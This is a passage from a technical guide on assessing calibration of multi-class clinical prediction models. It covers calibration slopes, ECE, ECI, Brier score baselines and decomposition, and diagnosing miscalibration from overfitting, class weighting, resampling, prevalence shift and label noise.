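The intercept and slope come from a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's own log-odds. Edlinger, Van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes*, write the one-vs-rest version for class $i$ as

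$$\ln\frac{P(Y=i)}{P(Y\neq i)} = a_i + b_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The calibration slope is $b_i$. Predictions are too extreme when the slope is below 1 and not extreme enough when it is above 1. The calibration intercept is the value of $a_i$ when $b_i$ is fixed at 1. It is positive when the model underestimates the probability of the class and negative when the model overestimates it. Some articles instead report the $a_i$ from the regression with a free slope, which measures something different, so the table gives both.

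| Class | Intercept, slope fixed at 1 | Slope | Intercept, slope free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | −0.85 | 0.64 | −0.15 |
| Borderline | 1.14 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Malignant | 0.25 | 0.67 | −0.09 |

The three slopes are almost the same. In every class the log-odds are about one and a half times as far from zero as the outcomes justify, even in the malignant class, where the O/E ratio showed no sign of a problem. The intercepts in the first column differ widely, but when the slope is estimated too, they are close to zero and within sampling error. This suggests that the model's main fault is overly extreme predictions, and that the shortfall of borderline tumours mostly results from them.

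A calibration slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 don't guarantee that the calibration curve lies on the diagonal, because they describe a straight line on the log-odds scale and the curve may bend. The slope can also exaggerate a small problem. In simulations by Edlinger and colleagues, multinomial models had slopes of about 1.3 to 1.4 for the middle of three categories in several scenarios, although their predicted risks were only modestly wrong.

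The sign of the calibration intercept is easy to misread. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports an intercept of −1.83 and a slope of 0.56 in 160 women, 23 of whom developed diabetes, and interprets the intercept as underestimation. By the usual rule, a negative intercept means overestimation, and the paper's other figures are consistent with this. The reported ECE is 0.341, and for a yes/no outcome the ECE can't exceed the sum of the average prediction and the prevalence. With a prevalence of about 15%, the average prediction must have been at least 19%, which is above the prevalence, and a value near 50% would fit all the published figures.

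### The multinomial version

A multinomial model compares each class with a reference class, and its calibration can be checked in the same form. With class 1 as the reference and $L_i = \ln(p_i/p_1)$, the regression is

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=i)}{P(Y=1)} = a_i + b_i L_i, \qquad i = 2, 3.$$

Gehringer and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether patients with rheumatoid arthritis who start methotrexate will reach low disease activity, fail to reach it, or stop because of side effects. For reaching low disease activity versus not reaching it, the calibration slope was 1.01 in the development data and 0.78 in new patients (95% interval 0.64 to 0.93). The intercept rose from 0.00 to 0.53, so new patients' odds of reaching low disease activity were about 1.7 times what the model predicted.

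These values depend on which class is the reference. Subtracting the equation for class 2 from the one for class 3 gives

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=3)}{P(Y=2)} = (a_3 - a_2) + b_3 L_3 - b_2 L_2.$$

If class 2 were the reference, the corresponding equation would be $a + b(L_3 - L_2)$, which has the same form only if $b_2 = b_3$. Changing the reference therefore changes the model being fitted. Van Calster and colleagues (2017) avoid this by including both log-ratios in each equation, which requires extra parameters. The predicted probabilities themselves don't depend on the reference.

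One-vs-rest slopes don't have this problem, and they can reveal errors that a check based on the model's own assumptions misses. Edlinger and colleagues simulated 200,000 patients and fitted ordinal models that wrongly assumed each predictor had the same effect at every cut-off between categories. Intercepts and slopes calculated under the same assumption were 0 and 1, but the slopes for individual categories were clearly off, and in one scenario an intermediate category had a negative slope. Edlinger and colleagues recommend separate intercepts and slopes for each category when the categories lead to different treatments, as the three kinds of ovarian tumour do. The multinomial version can't be calculated from the 600-patient tables because it needs each patient's whole probability vector.

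### Expected calibration error and the rare-class problem

For class $i$, with $n_b$ of the $N$ patients in bin $b$, the ECE is

$$\text{ECE}_i = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\bigr| = \frac{1}{N}\sum_b |O_b - E_b|,$$

where $\bar{y}_b$ is the observed frequency, $\bar{p}_b$ the mean prediction, and $O_b$ and $E_b$ the observed and predicted numbers of cases. The second form makes it easy to do by hand. For benign tumours the five differences are 11.0, 0.6, 1.0, 4.0 and 37.2 patients, which add up to 53.8, and 53.8/600 = 0.090. The same sum gives 26.2/600 = 0.044 for borderline and 34.0/600 = 0.057 for malignant tumours.

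The borderline class therefore has the best score, even though the model underestimates its total by half and estimates the totals for the other two classes to within 8%. Nearly all the predictions for the borderline class are close to zero. In the bin that holds 575 of the 600 patients, the observed frequency is about three times the mean prediction, but the absolute difference, which is what the ECE uses, is only 0.04.

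A rare class can hardly have a high ECE unless the model overestimates it. If the model had given every patient a borderline probability of zero, it would have missed all 50 borderline tumours, yet its ECE for that class would have been 50/600 = 0.083, still lower than its actual ECE for benign tumours. Comparing ECEs between classes therefore requires their prevalences. A simple correction is to divide each ECE by the class's prevalence. This gives the number of misplaced cases per actual case, which is 0.13 for benign, 0.52 for borderline and 0.23 for malignant tumours.

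Henning and colleagues found the same effect in two text collections with many labels, one of news articles and one of hospital notes. With equal-count bins, the ECE rose with label frequency, so the rarest labels seemed best calibrated, even though models usually learn common labels better. Their measure gives every bin equal weight and also chooses the bins differently. Equal weights alone wouldn't help much here. They give 0.107, 0.059 and 0.061 for the five-bin tables, so the borderline class still looks best calibrated by a narrow margin, and a bin of 4 patients counts as much as one of 575.

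Class-wise ECE is the average of the per-class values, here 0.063. Hegazy and colleagues note that the average can also weight classes by prevalence. That gives 0.078, of which the borderline class contributes less than 0.004, so the borderline error could double without noticeably changing the total. The ordinary ECE for confidence is about 0.09 and is even less informative about rare classes. All versions depend on the bins, and none shows whether the predicted probabilities are too high or too low.

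### Smooth-curve versions: ICI and ECI

Two measures replace the bins with a smooth calibration curve. Let $o_n$ be the height of the curve at patient $n$'s prediction $p_n$. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, define the integrated calibration index (ICI) as the average absolute distance between the two:

$$\text{ICI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n |p_n - o_n|.$$

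The ICI avoids arbitrary bin edges but depends on the smoothing method instead. Like the ECE, it is measured in units of probability, so it can be just as small for a rare class even when the relative error is large. Replacing the smoothed curve with bin frequencies would make the ICI almost the same as the ECE.

The estimated calibration index (ECI) squares the distances. In its original form it combines all classes and runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means that the model is certain of one class in every patient and another class always occurs. Real models come nowhere near that. With bin frequencies in place of a curve, the 600-patient model scores about 0.8, which sounds excellent. Edlinger and colleagues therefore rescaled the index by dividing by the value for a model with no predictive ability, whose curve is flat at the prevalence $\bar{y}$. For a single class this is

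$$\text{ECI} = \frac{\sum_n (p_n - o_n)^2}{\sum_n (p_n - \bar{y})^2}.$$

The rescaling changes the ranking of the classes.

| Class | Prevalence | ECE | ECE divided by prevalence | Rescaled ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.667 | 0.090 | 0.13 | 0.057 |
| Borderline | 0.083 | 0.044 | 0.52 | 0.186 |
| Malignant | 0.250 | 0.057 | 0.23 | 0.029 |

Borderline is now the worst class by a wide margin. Its predictions stay close to its prevalence, so the denominator is small and a given error counts for more. Ledger and colleagues used the rescaled version to compare six models, which is partly why the borderline class stood out there. A drawback is that a model with more spread-out predictions gets a larger denominator, whether or not the spread is justified. The rescaled ECI works best for comparing classes or models on the same patients, alongside the diagrams.

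### The Brier score and the no-skill baseline

The Brier score for a class is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (p_n - y_n)^2$. Computing it requires no bins or curve. Adding the scores for all classes gives the original multi-class version from 1950, which runs from 0 to 2. Many articles instead report the average over classes, called the macro Brier score.

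The score is hard to interpret on its own, because rare classes get low values automatically. Suppose a model ignores the patients' data and gives everyone the same probability $q$ of a class with prevalence $p$. A fraction $p$ of patients then have a squared error of $(1-q)^2$, and the rest have $q^2$. The Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

If a model gives every patient the same probability $q$ of having a class with prevalence $p$, its expected Brier score for that class is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$. This is lowest when $q = p$, where it equals $p(1-p)$. Any useful model has to score below that value, which is 0.25 for a class that half the patients have but only 0.0099 for a class with a prevalence of 1%.

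Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026), in *MIRROR*, show that a classifier's scores can look very good even when it barely improves on a simple baseline. They trained a neural network to detect 14 findings on chest X-rays and tested it on 12,000 images. It had an ECE of 0.018 and a macro Brier score of 0.0453. Always predicting each finding's prevalence, without looking at the image, would have given a macro Brier score of 0.0472, so the network improved on this baseline by only 0.0019, or 4%.

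The network never gave 11 of the 14 findings a probability of 0.5 or more. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy attribute this partly to poor calibration, but it isn't evidence of poor calibration by itself. Most of these findings are present in fewer than 5% of images, and a well-calibrated model with weak information about them would also rarely exceed 0.5. The network ranked images better than chance for every finding, with an average AUC of 0.729. One image can show several findings, so this is not strictly a multi-class task, but the baseline works the same way for any yes/no label.

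The ECE has no useful baseline of this kind. An uninformed model that predicts the test-set prevalence for every patient has an ECE of zero, which is better than any real model achieves.

### Separating calibration from discrimination

A Brier score can improve because the probabilities match the frequencies better or because the model separates patients better. If all the patients in a bin have the same prediction, the score splits exactly into three parts:

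$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{y}_b - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{no-skill score}}.$$

Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies in the bins differ from the overall prevalence. It is large when the model sorts patients into groups with very different risks, even if the probabilities it assigns to them are wrong. The split of the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty is approximate for real predictions because they vary within each bin.

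| Class | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | No-skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.128 | 0.009 | 0.102 | 0.222 |
| Borderline | 0.064 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.076 |
| Malignant | 0.092 | 0.004 | 0.099 | 0.188 |

The borderline class again has the lowest Brier score, but it is only 16% better than its baseline, compared with 42% for benign and 51% for malignant tumours. Its main weakness is resolution, because the model rarely identifies a borderline tumour. The model also underestimates the probability of this class twofold, but correcting that would lower the score only from 0.064 to about 0.061. The change in Brier score is therefore a poor test of whether recalibration has worked for a rare class.

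Log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. It also mixes calibration with discrimination, but it penalizes confident errors much more than squared error does. A borderline tumour with a predicted borderline probability of 0.04 adds 0.92 to the sum of squared errors, and one with a probability of 0.004 adds 0.99. Their terms in the one-vs-rest log loss are 3.2 and 5.5. The 12 borderline tumours in the lowest of the narrow bins make up 2% of the patients and account for 42% of the log loss for that class. The measure is therefore sensitive to the errors that matter most for a dangerous rare diagnosis, but a handful of patients can dominate it. A single probability of zero for the true class makes it infinite.

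### What the 2025 guidance recommends

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, late 2025), the final version of the 2024 preprint, assesses 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that on average no wrong model can score better than the correct probabilities. It should also have a clear purpose, either to describe statistical performance or to judge decisions by appropriately weighting the harms of each kind of error. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and the commonly used F1 score meets neither.

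Van Calster and colleagues (2024) recommend reporting four things: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the outcome. They advise against accuracy, F1 and similar summaries at a clinical threshold, and against the area under the precision-recall curve. They consider the O/E ratio, intercept, slope, ECE, ICI, ECI and Brier score acceptable but not essential. The first three give only a partial picture of calibration, and the next three do not show the direction of the error. For validation in new settings, they strongly recommend a calibration plot with intervals.

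Their example shows why properness matters. ADNEX underestimated the risk of malignancy in a sample of 894 women, with an O/E ratio of 1.23, a slope of 0.93 and an ECE of 0.091. Recalibrating it on the same women improved the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118, but accuracy at the 10% threshold fell from 79% to 69% because more women with benign tumours now exceeded the threshold. Anyone who judged the recalibration by accuracy would have rejected it, although net benefit was practically unchanged (0.443 before and 0.444 after).

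The preprint's rating of the ECE and ICI as strictly proper seems too generous. A measure is strictly proper if only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected score, but a model that gives everyone the true prevalence also has no calibration error in a large population, so it scores as well as the correct model on both measures. The preprint's simulation compared the correct model with ten altered ones, none of which gave everyone the same probability.

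The guidance addresses yes/no outcomes, though Van Calster and colleagues expect many of its principles to hold for unordered classes. Its advice on single probabilities also applies when each class is compared with the rest, so each class can have its own plot, AUC, distribution of predictions and, where a treatment depends on that class alone, net benefit. The guidance doesn't cover how to weigh the classes against each other, and its ratings of measures for one outcome need some adjustment for several. With three classes, the O/E ratio is the quickest way to find the class whose cases the model is attributing to another, though the ratio may be optional for a single yes/no model.

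### A minimum set for each class

For each class, a report should give at least:

- the number of cases and the class-specific diagram with its binned table
- the O/E ratio and the one-vs-rest calibration slope
- the Brier score next to its no-skill value $p(1-p)$.

An ECE or ECI is reasonable to add if the report also gives the bins or the smoothing method. The numerical part for the 600 patients would look like this.

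| Class | Cases | O/E ratio (95% interval) | Slope (95% interval) | Brier score (no-skill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 400 | 0.93 (0.89 to 0.97) | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | 0.128 (0.222) |
| Borderline | 50 | 2.02 (1.5 to 2.6) | 0.66 (0.50 to 0.83) | 0.064 (0.076) |
| Malignant | 150 | 1.05 (0.94 to 1.15) | 0.67 (0.57 to 0.76) | 0.092 (0.188) |

These intervals are large-sample approximations from the binned tables. An evaluator who has the individual predictions should instead use the bootstrap, which involves drawing 600 patients at random with replacement, recalculating every measure for every class, repeating this 1,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the results. Each patient drawn must be included with all their images or visits. Using the same draws for all the measures, as Nagarajan and Venkatapathy did, keeps the intervals consistent with each other.

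The bootstrap works poorly for the ECE when calibration is good. After recalibration, ADNEX had an ECE of 0.017 with a bootstrap interval from 0.019 to 0.050, which doesn't contain the estimate. Resampling adds random gaps to those already in the data, so nearly all the resampled values are too high. The O/E ratio and the slope can err in either direction, so their intervals are less affected.

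## Tracing miscalibration to its cause

The calibration slopes in the 600-patient set are all about 0.65, which points to a single fault in the whole model. Several causes produce curves of the same shape, so the curves alone aren't enough to identify the fault.

An investigator can narrow down the cause by comparing the model's calibration in training patients and held-out patients from the same hospital, then in those held-out patients and patients from other hospitals. If the error already appears in the held-out patients, it comes from the training method, the model's form or the recorded diagnoses. If it first appears at another hospital, it usually comes from a difference in the patients, the measurements or how doctors there make the diagnosis.

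### Overfitting and oversized logits

Most classifiers are trained to minimise log loss, which keeps falling as the logits grow, even after the model ranks the right class first for every training patient. With two classes, the loss for one patient is $\ln(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$, where the margin is the true class's logit minus the other one. Doubling all the logits doubles every margin, so if every margin is positive, scaling up the logits always lowers the loss.

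Some new patients have negative margins, and their losses grow. The table describes a hypothetical model that is right for every training patient and for 90% of new patients, and whose margins are all the same size.

| Size of margin | Confidence | Training log loss | Log loss in new patients | Accuracy in new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.33 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.42 | 90% |
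| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.80 | 90% |

The best margin for new patients is 2.2, which gives a confidence of 0.90. Training goes straight past it, and accuracy gives no warning.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made this problem widely known in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They compared a small image network from 1998, whose confidence roughly matched its accuracy, with a 110-layer network from 2016 that was far too confident. During training, the larger network's log loss on test images began to rise while its error rate was still falling. Making networks deeper or wider, or weakening the penalty on large weights, tended to worsen calibration.

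This finding doesn't hold for all neural networks. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the newest image models of that time were among the best calibrated, especially those that did not use convolutions. Networks can also differ widely in calibration on the same patients. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, predicted 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. The average ECE was 0.014 for their health-record network and 0.094 for their chest X-ray network. The age or type of a network is therefore a poor guide to its calibration.

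Boosted trees can overfit in the same way, because each round adds a tree that corrects the remaining training errors. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) varied the number of rounds from 10 to 500 on five public data sets, and the average ECE rose from 0.061 to 0.125.

On the class-specific diagrams, overfitting appears as predictions that are too extreme for every class, with similar slopes across classes. To confirm the cause, the evaluator can plot log loss and error rate in held-out patients after each round of training. If log loss rises while the error rate stays flat or falls, the logits have become larger than the evidence supports. Without a training log, the evaluator can compare the slope in training patients with the slope in held-out patients from the same hospital. The first is far above 1 if the network has fitted every training label, and the second is well below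 1 if the network has overfitted. For the 600 patients, a slope of about 0.65 means that a prediction of 0.99 should be roughly 0.95.

Random forests often err in the other direction. A forest averages the votes of many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the patients. If a patient certainly has a benign tumour but each tree has a 10% chance of voting wrongly, the forest predicts a probability of about 0.90 for benign. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana explained in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005) that errors near 0 or 1 can only pull the average inwards, which produces slopes above 1. Averaging also removes noise, so more trees usually help. In Liu's experiments, going from 5 to 300 trees cut the average ECE from 0.062 to 0.024. If the trees' votes vary widely for patients whose diagnosis is hardly in doubt, averaging is the likely cause.

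### What class weights do to the probabilities

Developers often give rare classes more weight in training so that the model doesn't miss them. This weighting changes what the probabilities mean, and in the ideal case an exact formula describes the change.

Suppose that patients with certain predictor values have true class probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, and that the model gives them $q_1, \dots, q_K$. If training multiplies the loss for class $i$ by $w_i$, the expected loss for these patients is

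$$-\sum_i w_i \pi_i \ln q_i, \qquad \text{with } \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one class to another must leave the loss unchanged. The derivative for class $i$ is $-w_i\pi_i/q_i$, so this ratio must be the same for all classes. Hence

$$q_i = \frac{w_i \pi_i}{\sum_j w_j \pi_j}.$$

The model predicts each class in proportion to its weight times its true probability. Dividing by the weights and renormalising recovers the true probabilities:

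$$\pi_i = \frac{q_i / w_i}{\sum_j q_j / w_j}.$$

If four classes have prevalences of 0.08, 0.55, 0.22 and 0.15, the usual "balanced" setting weights each class by the inverse of its prevalence. For an average patient, whose true probabilities equal the prevalences, every product $w_i\pi_i$ is 1, so the model gives each class a probability of 0.25. The table shows a patient who very probably belongs to the second class.

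| Class | Prevalence | Weight | True probability | Weight × true probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 12.5 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 0.80 | 1.45 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 4.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 6.67 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

The predicted probability of the rarest class is more than four times too high. A clinic that refers patients at a 10% probability of that class would refer this patient, even though the real risk is 4%.

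On the diagrams, the rarest class lies below the diagonal and the most common class lies above it. The size of the error depends on how well the model separates the classes. If it can't separate them at all, the O/E ratios here are 0.32, 2.2, 0.88 and 0.60. If it separates them perfectly, every true probability is 0 or 1 and the weights have no effect.

Class weights also show up in the multinomial calibration regression. They add $\ln(w_i/w_1)$ to each log-ratio, so the slopes should be 1 and the intercepts $-\ln(w_i/w_1)$. With the 55% class as the reference, the rarest class should have an intercept of about −1.9. The quickest check is to look for a class-weight or sampling option in the training code, divide the predicted probabilities by the weights and recalculate the O/E ratios. Balanced weights can't explain the 600-patient model's main error, because they would raise its borderline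 predictions, which are too low.

### Evidence on weighting and resampling

Resampling changes the class proportions in the training data and leaves the loss function unchanged. Oversampling repeats patient records from the rare class, undersampling discards records from the common one, and SMOTE creates artificial rare-class records by interpolating between real ones. In the ideal case, drawing a class three times as often has the same effect as giving it a weight of 3 in the loss.

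Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested all three methods with logistic regression in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, using simulations and data on ovarian cancer. Each method made the model strongly overestimate the probability of the rare class, without improving the AUC. The corrections balanced sensitivity and specificity better, but moving the classification threshold of an uncorrected model achieved much the same. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues extended the simulations to machine-learning methods in a follow-up, *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (2025). Uncorrected models were always calibrated at least as well as corrected ones, and recalibration could not always repair the miscalibration that the corrections caused.

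Liu's study is more reassuring about most of the methods, but not about undersampling. It used five public data sets with yes/no outcomes, only one of which, on diabetes, is clearly clinical. The common class was between 1.9 and 70 times as large as the rare one. Liu trained random forests and boosted trees with five-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times, and resampled only the training folds so that both classes were the same size. The table gives averages over all data sets and both kinds of model.

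| Training method | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.052 | 0.111 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.113 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.114 |
| Oversampling | 0.064 | 0.114 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.177 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.108 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.110 |

Recalibration on held-out data more than repaired the harm from SMOTE. But Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models, and the uncorrected models might have improved just as much, so the last two rows don't support resampling before recalibrating.

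Class weights had far less effect here than the formula implies. I think the main reason, at least for the forests, is that Liu let each tree grow until each leaf contained only one class. The proportion of each class in such a leaf is 0 or 1 whatever the weights are. The formula assumes a model whose predictions approach the true class proportions among similar patients, as those of a well-specified regression do with enough data.

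This also means that dividing by the weights can overcorrect. Liu applied the equivalent correction to boosted trees trained with SMOTE, and the ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096 on average and from 0.035 to 0.082 on one data set. Liu attributes this to interpolation, which changes the rare class's features as well as its frequency. That is plausible, but a model that had only partly adjusted to the new proportions would give the same result. In either case, the corrected probabilities need their own O/E ratios and diagrams before use.

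Undersampling harmed calibration most on the data set with a class ratio of 70 to 1, where it raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training sets of about 50 cases, because a balanced random sample of the same size gave an ECE of 0.397. But undersampling also produces a balanced sample of about 50, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sample size from that of the altered proportions. A fairer control would be 50 cases at the original prevalence of 1.4%. That sample would contain about one positive case, and a model trained on it would predict close to zero for nearly everyone, with a small ECE. The altered proportions therefore seem to be the main cause.

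### Upweighting in the intensive-care study

Lechuga López and colleagues tested weighting on clinical data. Their task is multi-label rather than multi-class, because a patient can have several of the 25 conditions at once. They gave more weight to patients who had a condition, with the largest increases for uncommon conditions. The table shows the results for their main model, which combines health records with X-rays.

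| Measure, averaged over conditions | Patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | With the condition | 0.496 | 0.215 |
| | Without it | 0.063 | 0.195 |
| | All | 0.135 | 0.197 |
| ECE, equal-count bins | With the condition | 0.661 | 0.400 |
| | Without it | 0.179 | 0.374 |
| | All | 0.029 | 0.203 |

Upweighting reduced the error in patients with the condition but increased it in those without. The overall figures got much worse. The AUC hardly changed (0.739 before, 0.742 after), so nearly all of the increase in the Brier score must come from miscalibration. With equal-width bins, the error fell in both groups, and the overall ECE rose only from 0.021 to 0.049.

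The separate errors for patients with and without a condition are easy to misread. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.2, and 20 of them have the condition. The observed frequency is 1 among those 20 and 0 among the other 80, so the errors are 0.8 and 0.2. A calibrated model for an uncommon condition would therefore show a large error among patients who have it, which Lechuga López and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. Raising all the predictions reduces the error among patients with the condition and increases it among the rest, whether or not calibration improves. To test calibration, the evaluator has to group patients by their prediction, not their diagnosis.

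### When weighting is worth it

People usually defend weighting by pointing out that some systems output only a class label. An unweighted model may almost never rank an 8% class first, which makes it useless for flagging that class. For a patient with true probabilities of 0.20, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.15 in the four-class example, the unweighted model picks the second class and the weighted model picks the first. If missing the first class does serious harm, the weighted model's label may be the better one.

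This is a fair point, but the clinic can get the same label by training without weights and then multiplying the model's probabilities by those weights, and it then has calibrated probabilities as well. Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani (2022), in *Deep learning model calibration for improving performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification*, found something similar with chest X-rays and retinal photographs. Recalibration significantly improved classification at a threshold of 0.5 but made no significant difference at a threshold chosen from the precision-recall curve. Weighting during training has an advantage only if it helps the model learn features of the rare class that it would otherwise miss, which would show up as a higher AUC for that class.

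Weighting did help with one other use in the intensive-care study, referring the model's most uncertain cases to a doctor. The AUC averaged over referral rates rose from 0.705 to 0.764. The referral rule treats predictions near 0.5 as the most uncertain. For a rare condition, those are also the highest predictions, so the rule removes the patients most likely to have it. Weighting partly avoids this problem by moving the predictions towards the middle, though a referral threshold suited to each condition might avoid it without distorting the probabilities.

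### A different hospital

A change in prevalence acts like unintended class weights. If the features have the same distribution within each class at both hospitals and only the class proportions differ, the correct probability of a class at the new hospital is proportional to its correct probability at the old hospital multiplied by the ratio of its new prevalence to its old prevalence.

Suppose a model is well calibrated at a hospital with the same mix as the 600 patients: 400 benign, 50 borderline and 150 malignant tumours. It then moves to a cancer centre where the corresponding counts per 600 patients are 300, 50 and 250. The multipliers are 0.75, 1 and 1.67.

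| Prediction (benign, borderline, malignant) | Correct probabilities at the cancer centre |
|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | (0.69, 0.12, 0.19) |
| (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) | (0.05, 0.07, 0.88) |

The model now overestimates the probability of benign tumours and underestimates that of malignant ones in both rows. For borderline tumours, a prediction of 0.10 is slightly too low in the first row and too high in the second, so the errors partly cancel and the borderline panel can stay close to the diagonal. An evaluator who checked only that class might conclude that the model had transferred well.

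Research data sets can create the same mismatch by design. In their most unbalanced chest X-ray experiment, Rajaraman and colleagues trained on 45 images with tuberculosis and 226 without, but tested on 100 of each. The odds of disease were five times higher in the test set, so if a model had learned the training proportions correctly, about half of the test images it gave a 0.17 probability of tuberculosis would show the disease. The model would look badly calibrated only because the test set had a different prevalence. Recalibrating it to a balanced test set would make it overestimate tuberculosis in any clinic where most patients don't have it.

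Prevalence can change without causing miscalibration. If the cancer centre sees older women, and the model already gives the correct risk at every age, more patients have cancer but the predictions remain right. Multiplying by the prevalence ratios would then make them wrong. One way to check whether prevalence is the cause is to compare the class proportions, apply the multipliers and see whether all the panels improve together. If they don't, the next possible causes to consider are differences in the patients or measurements that the model doesn't account for, such as a different ultrasound machine or a stricter referral policy. Separate diagrams for each age group, scanner or referral route can help to find them.

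### A model form that squeezes the middle classes

Some outcomes have a natural order, such as the severity of coronary artery disease. The standard model for them is the proportional-odds model, which gives each predictor one coefficient for every cut-off:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y \ge k)}{P(Y < k)} = \alpha_k + \beta^T x.$$

In the model, high blood pressure, for instance, must multiply the odds of having any disease and the odds of having the most severe disease by the same factor. If its real effects on the two differ, the fitted factor is a compromise between them.

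The middle classes are affected most. With three classes, the probability of the middle one is $P(Y \ge 2) - P(Y \ge 3)$, the gap between two S-shaped curves that differ only by a fixed distance $d = \alpha_2 - \alpha_3$. This gap can't exceed $(e^{d/2}-1)/(e^{d/2}+1)$. With $d = 1$, the model can't give any patient more than a 24.5% chance of the middle class, however clear the evidence.

Edlinger and colleagues found such ceilings in their data on 4,888 patients with suspected coronary disease, sorted into five categories from no disease to three-vessel disease. Statistical tests suggested that age and hypertension in particular broke the proportional-odds assumption. The models disagreed most about non-obstructive stenosis, the second-mildest category. The models' overall discrimination was almost identical, at 0.693 or 0.694, so the AUC would not have revealed the problem. The researchers'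 simulations showed that slopes calculated under the model's own assumption can't reveal it either.

The diagrams may look reasonable for the two outer classes while a middle class has a bad slope or predictions that stop at a ceiling. The evaluator can confirm the cause by fitting a multinomial model, which ignores the order of the classes, to the same predictors and comparing the two models' panels. The Alzheimer's model described earlier also uses ordered regression, so mild cognitive impairment is the class to check.

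Edlinger and colleagues generally recommend multinomial regression, but it needs more coefficients than proportional odds (48 compared with 15 in the coronary data). In simulations with only 100 training patients, it overfitted so much that it performed worse than the simpler models. This effect was smaller with 500 patients. Still, using multinomial regression when the proportional-odds assumption held did less harm than using proportional odds when it did not.

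### Uncertain or disputed diagnoses

Calibration compares predictions with recorded diagnoses, which can be wrong. Suppose a model's probabilities for malignancy are exactly right, but 5% of malignant tumours are recorded as benign and 5% of benign ones as malignant. Among patients with a predicted probability of 0.98, the recorded frequency of malignancy is $0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.93$. Among those with a predicted probability of 0.02, it is 0.07, so the model looks overconfident even though its probabilities are correct.

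Label errors of that size would explain the low end of the malignant panel, where the model predicts 0.02 and the observed frequency is 0.06. At the high end, they would lower the expected frequency from 0.925 only to 0.88, but the observed frequency is 0.81. Label errors can therefore explain at most part of the pattern.

A second pathologist can check this by rereading slides without seeing the prediction or the first diagnosis. These should include the 54 confident benign predictions that turned out borderline or malignant and a random sample of the 366 that were apparently correct. Rereading only the 54 would bias the check in the model's favour, because any diagnosis changed to benign would improve its results, while mistakes among the 366 would go unnoticed.

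Sometimes experts disagree because the evidence is ambiguous, and then no single label is correct. In *TwinTrack*, Kirscher, Ertl and colleagues (2026) studied a model that outlines pancreatic tumours on CT scans by giving each small volume of the scan a probability of being tumour. They recalibrated the model in several ways, using 40 scans that five experts had each outlined, and tested it on 64 others. The original model had an ECE of 0.0156. Recalibrating it to the proportion of experts who marked a volume as tumour reduced the ECE to 0.0147, while recalibrating it to a single expert raised the ECE to 0.0209.

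Fitting a separate recalibration for each expert and averaging the five results also gave 0.0209. This is puzzling because Kirscher and colleagues' derivation implies that averaging the five fits should give nearly the same result as fitting to the experts' average, at least where each expert's observed frequencies rise steadily with the prediction. Something other than the choice of label may therefore have contributed to the gap. The principle is still sound for diagnoses. If three of five pathologists call a tumour borderline, a prediction of 0.6 can describe their opinion well, but it would look wrong against any single pathologist's label.

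### From pattern to next check

Several causes can act at once, for example when a hospital installs an overfitted model that its developers trained with class weights. It makes sense to correct for the known causes first, starting with the weights, and then redraw the diagrams.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| All classes too extreme, with similar slopes below 1, at the development hospital | Overfitting | Held-out log loss by training round; slopes in training and held-out patients |
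| All classes too timid, with slopes above 1 | Averaging over trees, or too strong a penalty on large weights | Spread of the trees' votes in clear cases; refit with a weaker penalty |
| Rarest class overestimated and commonest underestimated, at the development hospital | Class weights or resampling | Training code; O/E ratios after dividing by the weights |
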